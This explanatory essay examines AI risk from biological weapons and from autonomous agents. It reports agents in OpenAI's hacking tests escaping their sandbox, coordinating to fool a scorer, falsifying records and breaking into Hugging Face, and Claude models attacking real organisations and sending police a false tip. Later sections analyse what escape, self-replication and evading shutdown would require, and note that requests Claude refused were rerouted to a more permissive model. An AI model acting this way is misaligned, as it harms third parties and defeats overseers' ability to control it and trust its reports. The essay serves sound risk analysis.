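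In 2001, someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. If that is right, one trained insider did more harm with biological weapons than Aum did with its scientists and its fortune. Very few people have both the training and the wish to kill.

### What forecasters expect

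The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first as things stood and then under various assumptions about AI.

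The institute repeated the exercise for the Active Site trial, this time with 30 expert forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the participants' answers before and after they learned the results.

| Survey | Assumption | Median chance in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, experts | None | 0.3% |
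| 2025, experts | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| 2025, experts | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| 2025, experts | The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |
| Follow-up, all | None, before the trial's results | 0.3% |
| Follow-up, all | None, after the trial's results | 0.2% |
| Follow-up, all | A later trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

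The safeguards in the fourth row are protections against people tricking AI models into giving dangerous answers, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The institute also asked about a ban on open-weight versions of the leading models.

The 1.5 percent figure is hard to take literally. Most respondents did not expect AI to match the team of virologists until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, so experts should then have put the risk at 1.5 percent. Yet the later group, surveyed when o3 was already out, gave a starting estimate of 0.3 percent. The second survey involved different people and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. But the experts of 2025 had probably imagined that a model able to pass the test would be more useful in a real laboratory than o3 turned out to be.

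The trial surprised most of the second group. Their median forecast was that 27 percent of the people with AI would succeed, about five times the actual figure, and the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Afterwards 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The group expected only 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

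An annual risk of 0.2 percent gives about a 0.4 percent chance, or one in 250, of such an epidemic by the end of 2028. That is above the one-in-a-thousand threshold suggested earlier for comparing worst cases. However, Parry and colleagues count accidental laboratory leaks as human-caused. If only a quarter of the risk came from deliberate attacks, the risk from those attacks would just reach the threshold.

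If an epidemic killed 1.4 million people, as GovAI's figures imply, a 0.2 percent chance of one each year would mean 2,800 expected deaths a year, half the number terrorists caused in 2025. A 1.5 percent chance would mean 21,000, nearly four times the 2025 number. The forecasters disagreed widely about the chance. In the first round of the second survey, a quarter of them put it at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

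### What AI changes for states

States have been able to kill on this scale for decades. In the Second World War, Japan's army spread plague and other diseases in China and killed many thousands of people. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, and then secretly ran the largest programme in history to develop them. The American government believes that Russia and North Korea have biological weapons programmes now, though both countries deny it.

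Chemical weapons show how much a state's resources matter. In 2013, according to the American government, Syria's army killed more than 1,400 people near Damascus with sarin. That is over 100 times as many as Aum killed in Tokyo with the same poison.

A state with good scientists has less to gain from AI than a beginner does, relative to what each can already do. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a government adds it to specialist staff, secret data and advanced laboratories. Filters on public models may not stop a government. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state determined to get at Mythos 5's biological abilities would have a significant chance of succeeding, for instance by stealing the model, though it does not believe states are making this a priority.

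Anthropic's September 2026 threat report gives a first look at what scientists with state backing do with AI. The company describes five cases, all involving working scientists in places where it does not offer its models:

- An online platform gave dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, hidden access to Claude. Anthropic's filter blocked a funding application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. The platform's developers later sent requests that Claude would refuse to a more permissive model.
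- A researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept this work on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help.
- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 write an entire funding application in about an hour, for research on relatives of the smallpox virus.
- Two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study or redesign toxins. One told it to keep the toxins' descriptions vague in official progress reports. The filters hardly interfered, because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons.

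None of this shows that anyone was building a weapon. Research on how a virus spreads can lead to a vaccine, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says it considers the cases evidence of research with possible military uses, not of an imminent biological threat.

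Intent is particularly hard to judge here because the scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet programme believed they were doing basic or defensive science. An AI company that reads a scientist's questions could be misled in the same way.

Whether a state uses biological weapons depends mainly on its own decision. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis arguing that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to deter a state. A government that released a contagious disease would risk infecting its own people and its allies, and it would face retaliation, possibly nuclear, if anyone traced the attack. Germs are also slow and unpredictable on a battlefield.

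AI does not make these consequences less severe. But it could weaken deterrence by helping a government make a disease that seemed easier to control or looked like a natural outbreak, because the government might then expect to escape the consequences. There is no public evidence that any state has done this. A desperate government might also stop caring about the consequences, with or without AI.

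## What harm have AI systems done without being told to?

Until recently, most examples of rogue AI came from thought experiments and small laboratory cases. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers without being told to. By the end of October, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed a series of less serious incidents. Autonomous AI attackers therefore already exist, but one that could keep attacking after its developer tried to stop it is still hypothetical.

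### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a particular flaw and asks it to break in using that flaw. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data from inside the system.

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and to work well with other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the prototype was responsible for most of the attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with serious hacking. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

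Some of the agents' tasks were impossible because ExploitGym's developers had mistakenly included flaws that nobody could use to break in. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The agents got past the restrictions meant to keep them apart and off the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of what they did next. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. About 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

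The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they expected the scoring program to also read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They spent days trying to fool this check, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check, in which case the agents could have passed by submitting their flags on the first night.

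OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, saying the agents thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Either way, they were trying to cheat on a test, and there is no sign that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face.

The agents' teamwork was more sophisticated than their motive. One agent became an organiser and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

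The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 percent of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Kapoor and Narayanan were somewhat reassured by how poor the agents were at hiding their actions, and the attack was discovered quickly, but some of the agents were clearly trying to get better at hiding them.

### Four and a half days

The attack lasted about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026). The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions.

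The agents ran their own programs on 41 of the company's server processes, copied four private collections of code and took passwords and keys for several internal services. They got from their first foothold to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They reached five customers' datasets, which seemed to contain material related to the tests. They also altered some private source code, but Dubach reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped.

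The agents also used a leaked password to store stolen material in a stranger's account at a second service, and took over a program run by a customer of a third. OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage at either service.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring system uses AI to pick out suspicious activity. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether any of its own data was affected.

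On 19 July, agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems and set off an alarm. While investigating, staff happened to find stolen Hugging Face passwords, and on 20 July they realised that the attackers were probably OpenAI's own agents, which had first reached the internet twelve days earlier.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about the hacking test, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop it. A week later, the agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed some of the weaknesses and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. It concedes that some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response.

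METR's investigation has limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which left out the incidents in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It had to rely on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" for much of the reading, so its numbers are estimates. The main events are not in serious doubt, because Hugging Face had reconstructed much of the attack from its own records before it knew who the attackers were.

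### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the tests.

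Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped program on a public website for programmers. It considered that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real computers ran the program within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used passwords from it to get further into that company's systems.
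- A research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company. When it concluded that the company was real, it stopped.

The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September it called Claude's actions misaligned. It had changed one of the records to make it clearer that Claude was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still attacked. But Anthropic also stressed that Claude had never coordinated with other agents, tried to hide its actions or departed from the exercise it was given.

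In October, Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases, which its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four kinds. Claude ran commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was supposed to require payment or permission, and got around limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

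One case involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, visit randomly chosen web pages, make up a task for each one and carry it out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the company had not ruled out filling in forms. A sensible person would have known, without being told, not to invent evidence in a murder case.

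The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip therefore did almost no harm, but it could have wasted police time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person if a detective had read it.

This small incident took much longer to notice than the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic found the tip in its records on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it (Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026)). It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring will catch such behaviour.

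Later in October, Anthropic published its analysis of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines leading models. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)).

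The public record is incomplete. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log every incident and investigate the worst. The companies largely decide what to disclose. For example, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and used it to cheat during tests, and CTech reports that OpenAI officials knew about this for weeks before Reuters made it public.

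### Is rogue AI already here?

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that rogue AI is already here. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for his view, because hundreds of agents knowingly went beyond their task, attacked an unrelated company, and in some cases falsified their records.

Critics note that these agents were in a hacking test with their safety filters switched off. OpenAI had asked them to hack, trained them to be persistent, and unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. It says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, and Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own incidents. Axios also wrote in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that the disclosures raised questions about how AI companies secure their tests.

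The most serious break-ins all came from hacking tests, as the critics say, but the same tendency has shown up in ordinary work. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training could not open the linked files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to break through to the internet to get them. Five days later, another agent used a stranger's leaked password to look for a missing file about proteins on Hugging Face. Haiku 4.5 was also not in a hacking test when it wrote to the police. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it ought to stop.

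The frequency of such incidents is also hard to estimate. Claude broke into real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. In the British tests, it took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The counts cover different models and define misbehaviour differently, but the gap between them is so wide that neither is much use for predicting what a model will do for an ordinary customer.

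If Krueger is right, we should expect AI systems to do unrequested harm in everyday products too, even with the safeguards on, and the harm to grow as the models become more capable. Amodei goes further and extrapolates from the Hugging Face swarm to a catastrophe. If the critics are right, serious incidents should become rare once companies seal off their tests properly, and released models should cause little more than nuisances.

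The number of new disclosures is a poor way to decide between the two readings. Companies have only recently started searching their old records, so more announcements would be expected for a while under either one. The false tip, for instance, became public in October but dated from before Anthropic had begun its review. The date of an incident and the safeguards in place at the time are better evidence. A serious attack in 2027 by a released model with all its usual safeguards running would strongly support Krueger's reading. If companies ran thousands of agents in properly sealed tests for a year without a break-in, the critics would look right about the main cause.

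Everyday use already provides a little evidence. A study funded by the UK AI Security Institute found that reports of AI systems deceiving users or evading safeguards rose fivefold between late 2025 and early 2026, according to *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions*. That fits Krueger's reading, but many more people were using agents by early 2026, and they may have become quicker to report bad behaviour.

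For now, the critics seem right that the worst incidents needed unusual conditions, and Krueger seems right that the underlying behaviour can occur without them. Whether it becomes a serious threat depends partly on whether an AI could continue it after people noticed.

### What a lasting threat would need

The Hugging Face agents were easy to stop once OpenAI knew about them. Many of their runs ended on 12 July, and the message board was fairly quiet by the end of the next day. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped running the prototype altogether. To survive such a response, an AI would need money, computing power, somewhere else to run, and aims that outlast a single task.

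The first requirement is the hardest to avoid. A model consists of its weights, a file of numbers that training produces. The agents sent commands to Hugging Face's computers, but the weights stayed with OpenAI, so OpenAI could shut down every agent at once. To survive a shutdown, an AI would have to copy its weights to computers that its developer does not control. Anthropic found that Claude had not tried to do this in any of its three July incidents.

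However, after shutting down a group of agents, a developer may still have to deal with stolen keys and learned habits. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to an internal service. The prototype had also been in training while the first message boards existed. After OpenAI blocked the original method of setting up a board, agents running on the prototype found another.

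An escaped AI would also have to pay for things. Mythos 5 ran into this problem when it tried to get an email address for its booby-trapped program. The email provider required a phone number, and Mythos 5 tried several ways to get the money for one. When they all failed, it found a free provider that didn't require a number. One way to get money is to mine cryptocurrency with stolen computing power, and researchers reported that an agent called ROME secretly diverted computing power to do this during its training.

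Running a leading model takes expensive chips. Suppose, with an invented price, that one server able to run it costs $20 an hour to rent. Keeping it going for a year would cost

$20 × 24 × 365 = $175,200.

A hundred such servers would cost about $17.5 million, less than the $22 million ransom in the Change Healthcare attack, so a single successful extortion could pay for them. But the AI would need some of the servers before it could earn the money, and large cloud companies check their customers' identities. It could hijack computers instead, but the owners of sufficiently powerful ones tend to notice when someone else is using them.

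Finally, the AI would need a reason to keep operating. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has little use for money or another computer to run on once the test is over. An agent with an open-ended task, such as making as much money as possible from a trading account, would have more reason to keep itself running, because it cannot continue the task if somebody switches it off. This requirement has the least evidence behind it, since none of the 2026 incidents has shown an AI pursuing a harmful aim of its own across many separate tasks.

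### Tests of self-replication

In April 2025, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that test whether models can carry out the practical steps of copying themselves. The tasks cover getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a guarded system, starting the copy on another computer and keeping it running.

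Black and colleagues tested five AI models on 20 groups of tasks related to self-replication. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent in 15 groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent cloud computers and steal model weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

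These scores are generous because they count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model with only a 10 percent chance on each attempt would then score

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

A real escape might allow only one attempt, since a failure could alert the developer. Every step would also have to work. A model with a 60 percent chance at each of five steps would complete all five only about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). A model can therefore do well on most parts of the test and still be unlikely to escape.

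The RepliBench scores are now weak evidence of what AI systems cannot do. In December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent, although the tests were still much simpler than the real world. The models of late 2026 are also far better at hacking than any that Black and colleagues tested.

The summer's incidents are more recent evidence, and they involved real defences. The agents at OpenAI found other people's passwords, ran programs on computers they had no right to use and found new ways onto the internet after staff had closed the old ones. An AI would need the same skills to escape. The incidents are much weaker evidence of whether an AI could cover its own running costs for months or steal the weights of a leading model, which developers guard more carefully than a test environment.

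### The damage compared

Human attackers have done far more recorded damage than autonomous AI. Autonomous agents have broken into Hugging Face and a few other organisations, copied code and data, knocked out a service at OpenAI and sent the police a tip that nobody read. There is no good estimate of the cost, but if it came to $50 million, that would be about a quarter of one percent of the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing to online crime in 2025, and half a percent of the estimated damage from NotPetya alone. The incidents have killed nobody, whereas terrorists killed more than 5,500 people in 2025. Agents have been capable of such break-ins for a much shorter time than people have, so the gap is a poor guide to the next two years. But even a hundred times the assumed $50 million would be well below the losses from online crime.

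## Would the limits on human attackers also hold back an autonomous AI?

For decades, capable and hostile people have been able to exploit the same weak passwords, unpatched software and open institutions that an AI could exploit today. They have stolen billions of dollars and killed thousands of people, but they have not brought down a modern society. A sceptic can infer that an autonomous AI using the same weaknesses would probably not bring one down either.

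José Luis Ricón takes the danger from AI seriously on the whole, but in *Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 essay on the blog Nintil, he was unsure whether an advanced AI would make hacking much worse than it was going to get anyway, because the internet was already "a nasty Hobbesian jungle". He gave a similar example from biology. Scientists had rebuilt the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered online. The work cost about $100,000 and reportedly took no exceptional skill, yet no terrorist had done anything like it.

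How far this reasoning applies to an AI depends on why society has survived human attacks. Backups, repair crews and the variety of the world's computer systems would hinder an AI just as they have hindered people. But if human attackers failed because they were few, slow, short of money or afraid of prison, those limits might not stop an AI.

There have also been very few serious attempts. The states that could do the most damage rely on the same trade and banks as their rivals, and they fear retaliation. Aum Shinrikyo wanted an apocalypse but apparently produced a harmless strain of anthrax. Some attackers have held back. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, but the criminals behind it hardly used those computers, apparently because the worm had attracted so much attention. Defenders had only partly contained it, so the criminals' caution probably spared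 victims a good deal of harm.

### An AI as a threat actor

Security analysts profile the gangs and spy agencies they track, covering who the attackers are, what they can do, what equipment they depend on and whom they attack. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) contains such profiles of an AI outside human control, based on earlier research and interviews with 14 experts.

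One profile describes an agent that escapes its developer and gathers computing power and money. It has no particular enemy, but it harms people by taking what it needs from whoever has it. The other describes an agent that an institution has put in charge of something important, such as military supplies, and that pursues its goals in ways nobody intended. It doesn't have to break in, because the institution has given it access. Bollinger and colleagues think that an AI could already cause harm in this second way, but that the escaped agent would need abilities no system has fully demonstrated.

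The profiles are partly guesswork, because analysts normally write them about attackers someone has observed, and Bollinger and colleagues finished theirs in June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The profiles still help test the sceptic's inference, because they show which of an ordinary criminal's circumstances an AI would share.

### Labour, speed and coordination

People who can break into a well-defended network are scarce and take years to train. A developer with a model that can do it can run many copies. Holden Karnofsky built an argument on this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He imagined a system that could do whatever a person can do from a computer, without assuming it would be cleverer than people. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that its developer could use the training computers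 to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky compared the copies to a hostile population on another planet that could reach us only through the internet, and thought we should worry about either.

Ricón replied that Karnofsky had counted calculations and forgotten memory. GPT-3, a well-known model of the time, took up 350 gigabytes. Its developer had reportedly trained it on 1,024 chips with 32 gigabytes each, enough to hold

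1,024 × 32 ÷ 350 ≈ 94 copies.

Ricón allowed for a hundredfold improvement, which would still give fewer than 10,000 copies. The objection is sound for copies, but there can be many more agents than copies, because one copy in memory can work on many agents' requests at once. AI companies serve millions of customers this way. The true figure for a system like Karnofsky's would probably be between the two estimates.

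A near-term attack would need far fewer than hundreds of millions of agents. The swarm at OpenAI had about 1,200. Conti, one of the largest ransomware gangs, probably had around a hundred people on its payroll. A shortage of skilled labour therefore limits an AI much less than it has limited human attackers in the past. But it also limits today's human attackers less, since they can run agents too. It was already much less of a limit for the undergraduates in the Changsha group.

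The same is true of speed. *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (Schneier, 2021) predicted that AI would change how fast and how widely hackers work, while society's defences had developed to deal with people. Much of the essay is about legal loopholes. A tax authority can close a few a year but could not cope if an AI found thousands. Software companies now have a similar problem with flaws in their programs, as the outages from rushed updates in November 2026 showed.

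Schneier expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can use it to find flaws before they release a program. He thought the transition would be dangerous because so many old systems would still be in use. Many still will be at the end of 2028, so attackers probably have the advantage in the near term. But some steps in an attack will stay slow. An agent that sends a deceptive email still has to wait for somebody to open it, and an agent that works very fast is easier to notice.

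Difficulty coordinating has held back human groups. Members have to meet, explain things to each other and settle quarrels, and some of them defect. The Conti gang's internal chats leaked in 2022, days after it sided with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. Ricón imagines everyone at Google sharing thoughts directly and thinking 100 times as fast, to convey what an AI might do without such problems.

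OpenAI's agents were far from that, but they organised themselves without a human manager. The programmer Simon Willison notes that they built their message board on a server meant for storing software packages. Amodei says they acted like a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Hundreds of the agents spent days on a check that probably didn't exist, whereas a more varied group of people might have included someone who doubted it. A trick or filter that stops one copy also has a good chance of stopping the rest. The need to coordinate therefore limits an AI less than it limits people, but agreeing so easily is also a weakness.

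### Punishment, restraint and money

No one can send an AI to prison or retaliate against its cities. How much this matters depends on which human attackers the AI is compared with. A ransomware gang in Russia that leaves Russian companies alone has little to fear from the FBI, so the threat of punishment does little to restrain it. The threat of retaliation restrains governments more, because they have the most to lose, and they are also the attackers that can do the most damage.

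The nearest equivalent to punishment for an AI is that its developer might shut it down or retrain it. Bollinger and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models moved another model to a different server to save it from deletion. If models behave this way outside experiments, the threat of a shutdown might lead them to hide what they are doing rather than stop. OpenAI's agents reacted similarly when they expected the scorer to disqualify them. So fear of punishment restrains an AI less than it restrains human attackers, and AI tools do little to free those attackers from it.

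Extortion gangs also hold back because they need victims who can still pay and who believe paying will help. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the gang responsible said it wanted money and had not meant to create problems for society.

An AI might have a similar reason for restraint, depending on its goals. Ricón argues that an AI that still relied on people for electricity and equipment would not begin by releasing a plague. An AI that funded itself by theft would need an economy to steal from, and this would limit it about as much as it limits a gang.

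An agent with a single task has no such stake in anyone's future. Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident in December 2025 in which Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent deleted the working system and rebuilt it, which took the service down for 13 hours. The agent wasn't malicious, but it had no interest in keeping the service running while it worked. This limit holds back such an agent less than it does a thief.

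Money, by contrast, limits an AI more than a human attacker. A hacker can lie low for a year with a laptop and somewhere to live, but an AI has to pay for computing power for as long as it runs, and it can't open a bank account because it has no legal identity.

Agents are getting better at handling such problems. In an experiment called CRUX, which Bollinger and colleagues also describe, researchers had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. The agent needed almost no help, and the project cost about $1,000. Partway through, the agent reorganised its work and cut its running costs by a factor of ten without being asked. It also made up a phone number when it could have asked the researchers for the real one. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can economise and get through paperwork, but the researchers paid its bills, so CRUX did not test whether an agent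 could support itself.

### Physical access and accomplices

The need for physical access limits an autonomous AI more than it limits human attackers. Operators keep some of the most dangerous equipment, such as the controls of nuclear power stations, off the internet. Stuxnet reached Iran's centrifuges because someone plugged in an infected USB drive. Ricón looked for a case in which hackers had taken remote control of an isolated computer without that kind of help, and found none. A human spy can leave a USB drive in a car park, but an AI has to get somebody else to do it.

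Karnofsky answers that AIs without physical access could recruit people by paying, deceiving or threatening them, and could operate machines remotely. This is possible, but recruiting each person takes time, and any of them might go to the police. A better reply is that attackers now need physical access less often. Supermarkets, for example, have connected their own freezers to the internet. An institution that puts an AI agent in charge of its equipment, as in the second profile by Bollinger and colleagues, has removed this barrier for the agent.

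Accomplices limit human attackers partly because police can turn them into informants, read their messages and follow the money between them. Bollinger and colleagues point out that an AI has no associates or ideology for investigators to trace. Its connection to its developer should be fairly easy to find at first, but would fade as the AI acquired its own equipment. An AI also doesn't need a second hacker, though by now neither does a person, as the French-speaking activist showed.

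An AI would need other people's help with physical tasks more than a human criminal does. Ricón suggests it might get that help by posing as a reclusive engineer with an inheritance, registering a company online and hiring an assistant to go to meetings on its behalf. North Korean IT workers already do something similar. They take remote jobs at American companies under false names, and have relied on Americans to receive the companies' laptops and keep them running at home. The scheme has worked many times, which shows that a worker can fool an employer they never meet. But American prosecutors have sent some of the helpers to prison, so relying on people would also make an AI's scheme vulnerable.

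The table compares an autonomous AI with human attackers of the past, and adds whether AI tools have loosened the same limit for people.

| Limit | How it binds an autonomous AI | Do AI tools loosen it for people? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled labour | Less | Yes | About 1,200 agents worked together at OpenAI |
| Speed | Less | Yes | The agents gained wide control at Hugging Face in under 13 hours |
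| Coordination | Less, but copies share mistakes | Partly | The agents organised themselves, then spent days on a check that probably didn't exist |
| Fear of punishment | Less | No | The agents expected disqualification and tried to fool the scorer |
| Keeping the victim able to pay | Less for an agent with one task; equally for an AI that lives by theft | No | Amazon's coding agent deleted a working system |
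| Money | More, unless it steals computing power | A little | Claude Mythos 5 couldn't pay for a phone number |
| Physical access | More | A little | Stuxnet needed somebody to plug in a USB drive |
| Accomplices | Less for hacking, more for physical work | Yes for hacking | North Korea's remote workers need helpers in America |

A criminal who runs the same model as an autonomous AI has the same advantages in labour and speed. The AI differs mainly in that punishment doesn't frighten it and it may have no reason to spare its victims. These differences affect an attacker's willingness to do something terrible more than its ability. The sceptic's inference from human limits to AI limits is therefore fairly good for attacks that determined people have tried and failed to carry out, such as spreading disease over a city, but poor for attacks that people chose not to carry out even though they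 could. Chinese hackers are inside American infrastructure, for example, but China's restraint is no evidence of what an agent with the same access would do.

### Amodei's forecast and the replies to it

Amodei expects these limits to matter much less soon. In September 2026, he forecast that a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027. He estimated that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and thought it would keep rising if AI grew more powerful without better guardrails. Even $200 billion would be 20 times the White House's estimate of the damage from NotPetya.

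He bases this on the Hugging Face attack, where he thinks the agents lacked only the ability to cause a catastrophe, and on AI's faster progress since the summer. He presents the forecast as a worry about what a swarm could do, so it would not be wrong just because no swarm had done it by September 2027.

Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, objected that the argument skips steps. He told Sabin that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots without having to show how to get "from the concept to reality". This seems right. To build such a botnet, a swarm would have to find flaws in many kinds of device, install programs that survive restarts and updates, and keep giving orders while companies and police tried to cut it off. Sabin found few specifics in Amodei's essay about how this would happen. There is also no published calculation behind the figure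 of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security company iVerify, thinks that taking over the entire internet is nearly impossible even for AI agents, because the internet is made up of so many different networks and technologies. Dhamani also suggested that it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

The variety of the world's connected devices is a very strong objection to the idea that an AI swarm could control most of them. But a swarm would need far fewer devices to cut people off from services they depend on. In October 2016, a botnet called Mirai, made up of perhaps 100,000 devices, many of them cameras and home routers, attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites were unreachable for much of the day in parts of America and Europe. People had built Mirai largely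 by trying default passwords.

The internet is also less varied than it looks, because so many people use the same programs. Sabin mentions that human researchers at the security company Calif used AI models to help build a demonstration worm for WeChat, a Chinese messaging app with more than a billion users. The worm could take over an account, read its private messages and spread to the owner's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. WeChat's owner can fix a flaw for everyone at once, but until it does, the flaw could expose a large part of a country.

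Some security professionals think swarms are already dangerous. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making passable decisions very quickly could cause real disruption. Rahul Madduluri estimates many billions of dollars in damage, and NotPetya, which began with a single software supplier, is a precedent for that. Madduluri and Dhamani could both be right, since a swarm might do $10 billion of damage without coming close to controlling the internet. Amodei's figure is at least 20 times higher, and neither the Hugging Face attack nor any earlier cyberattack gives much support for it.

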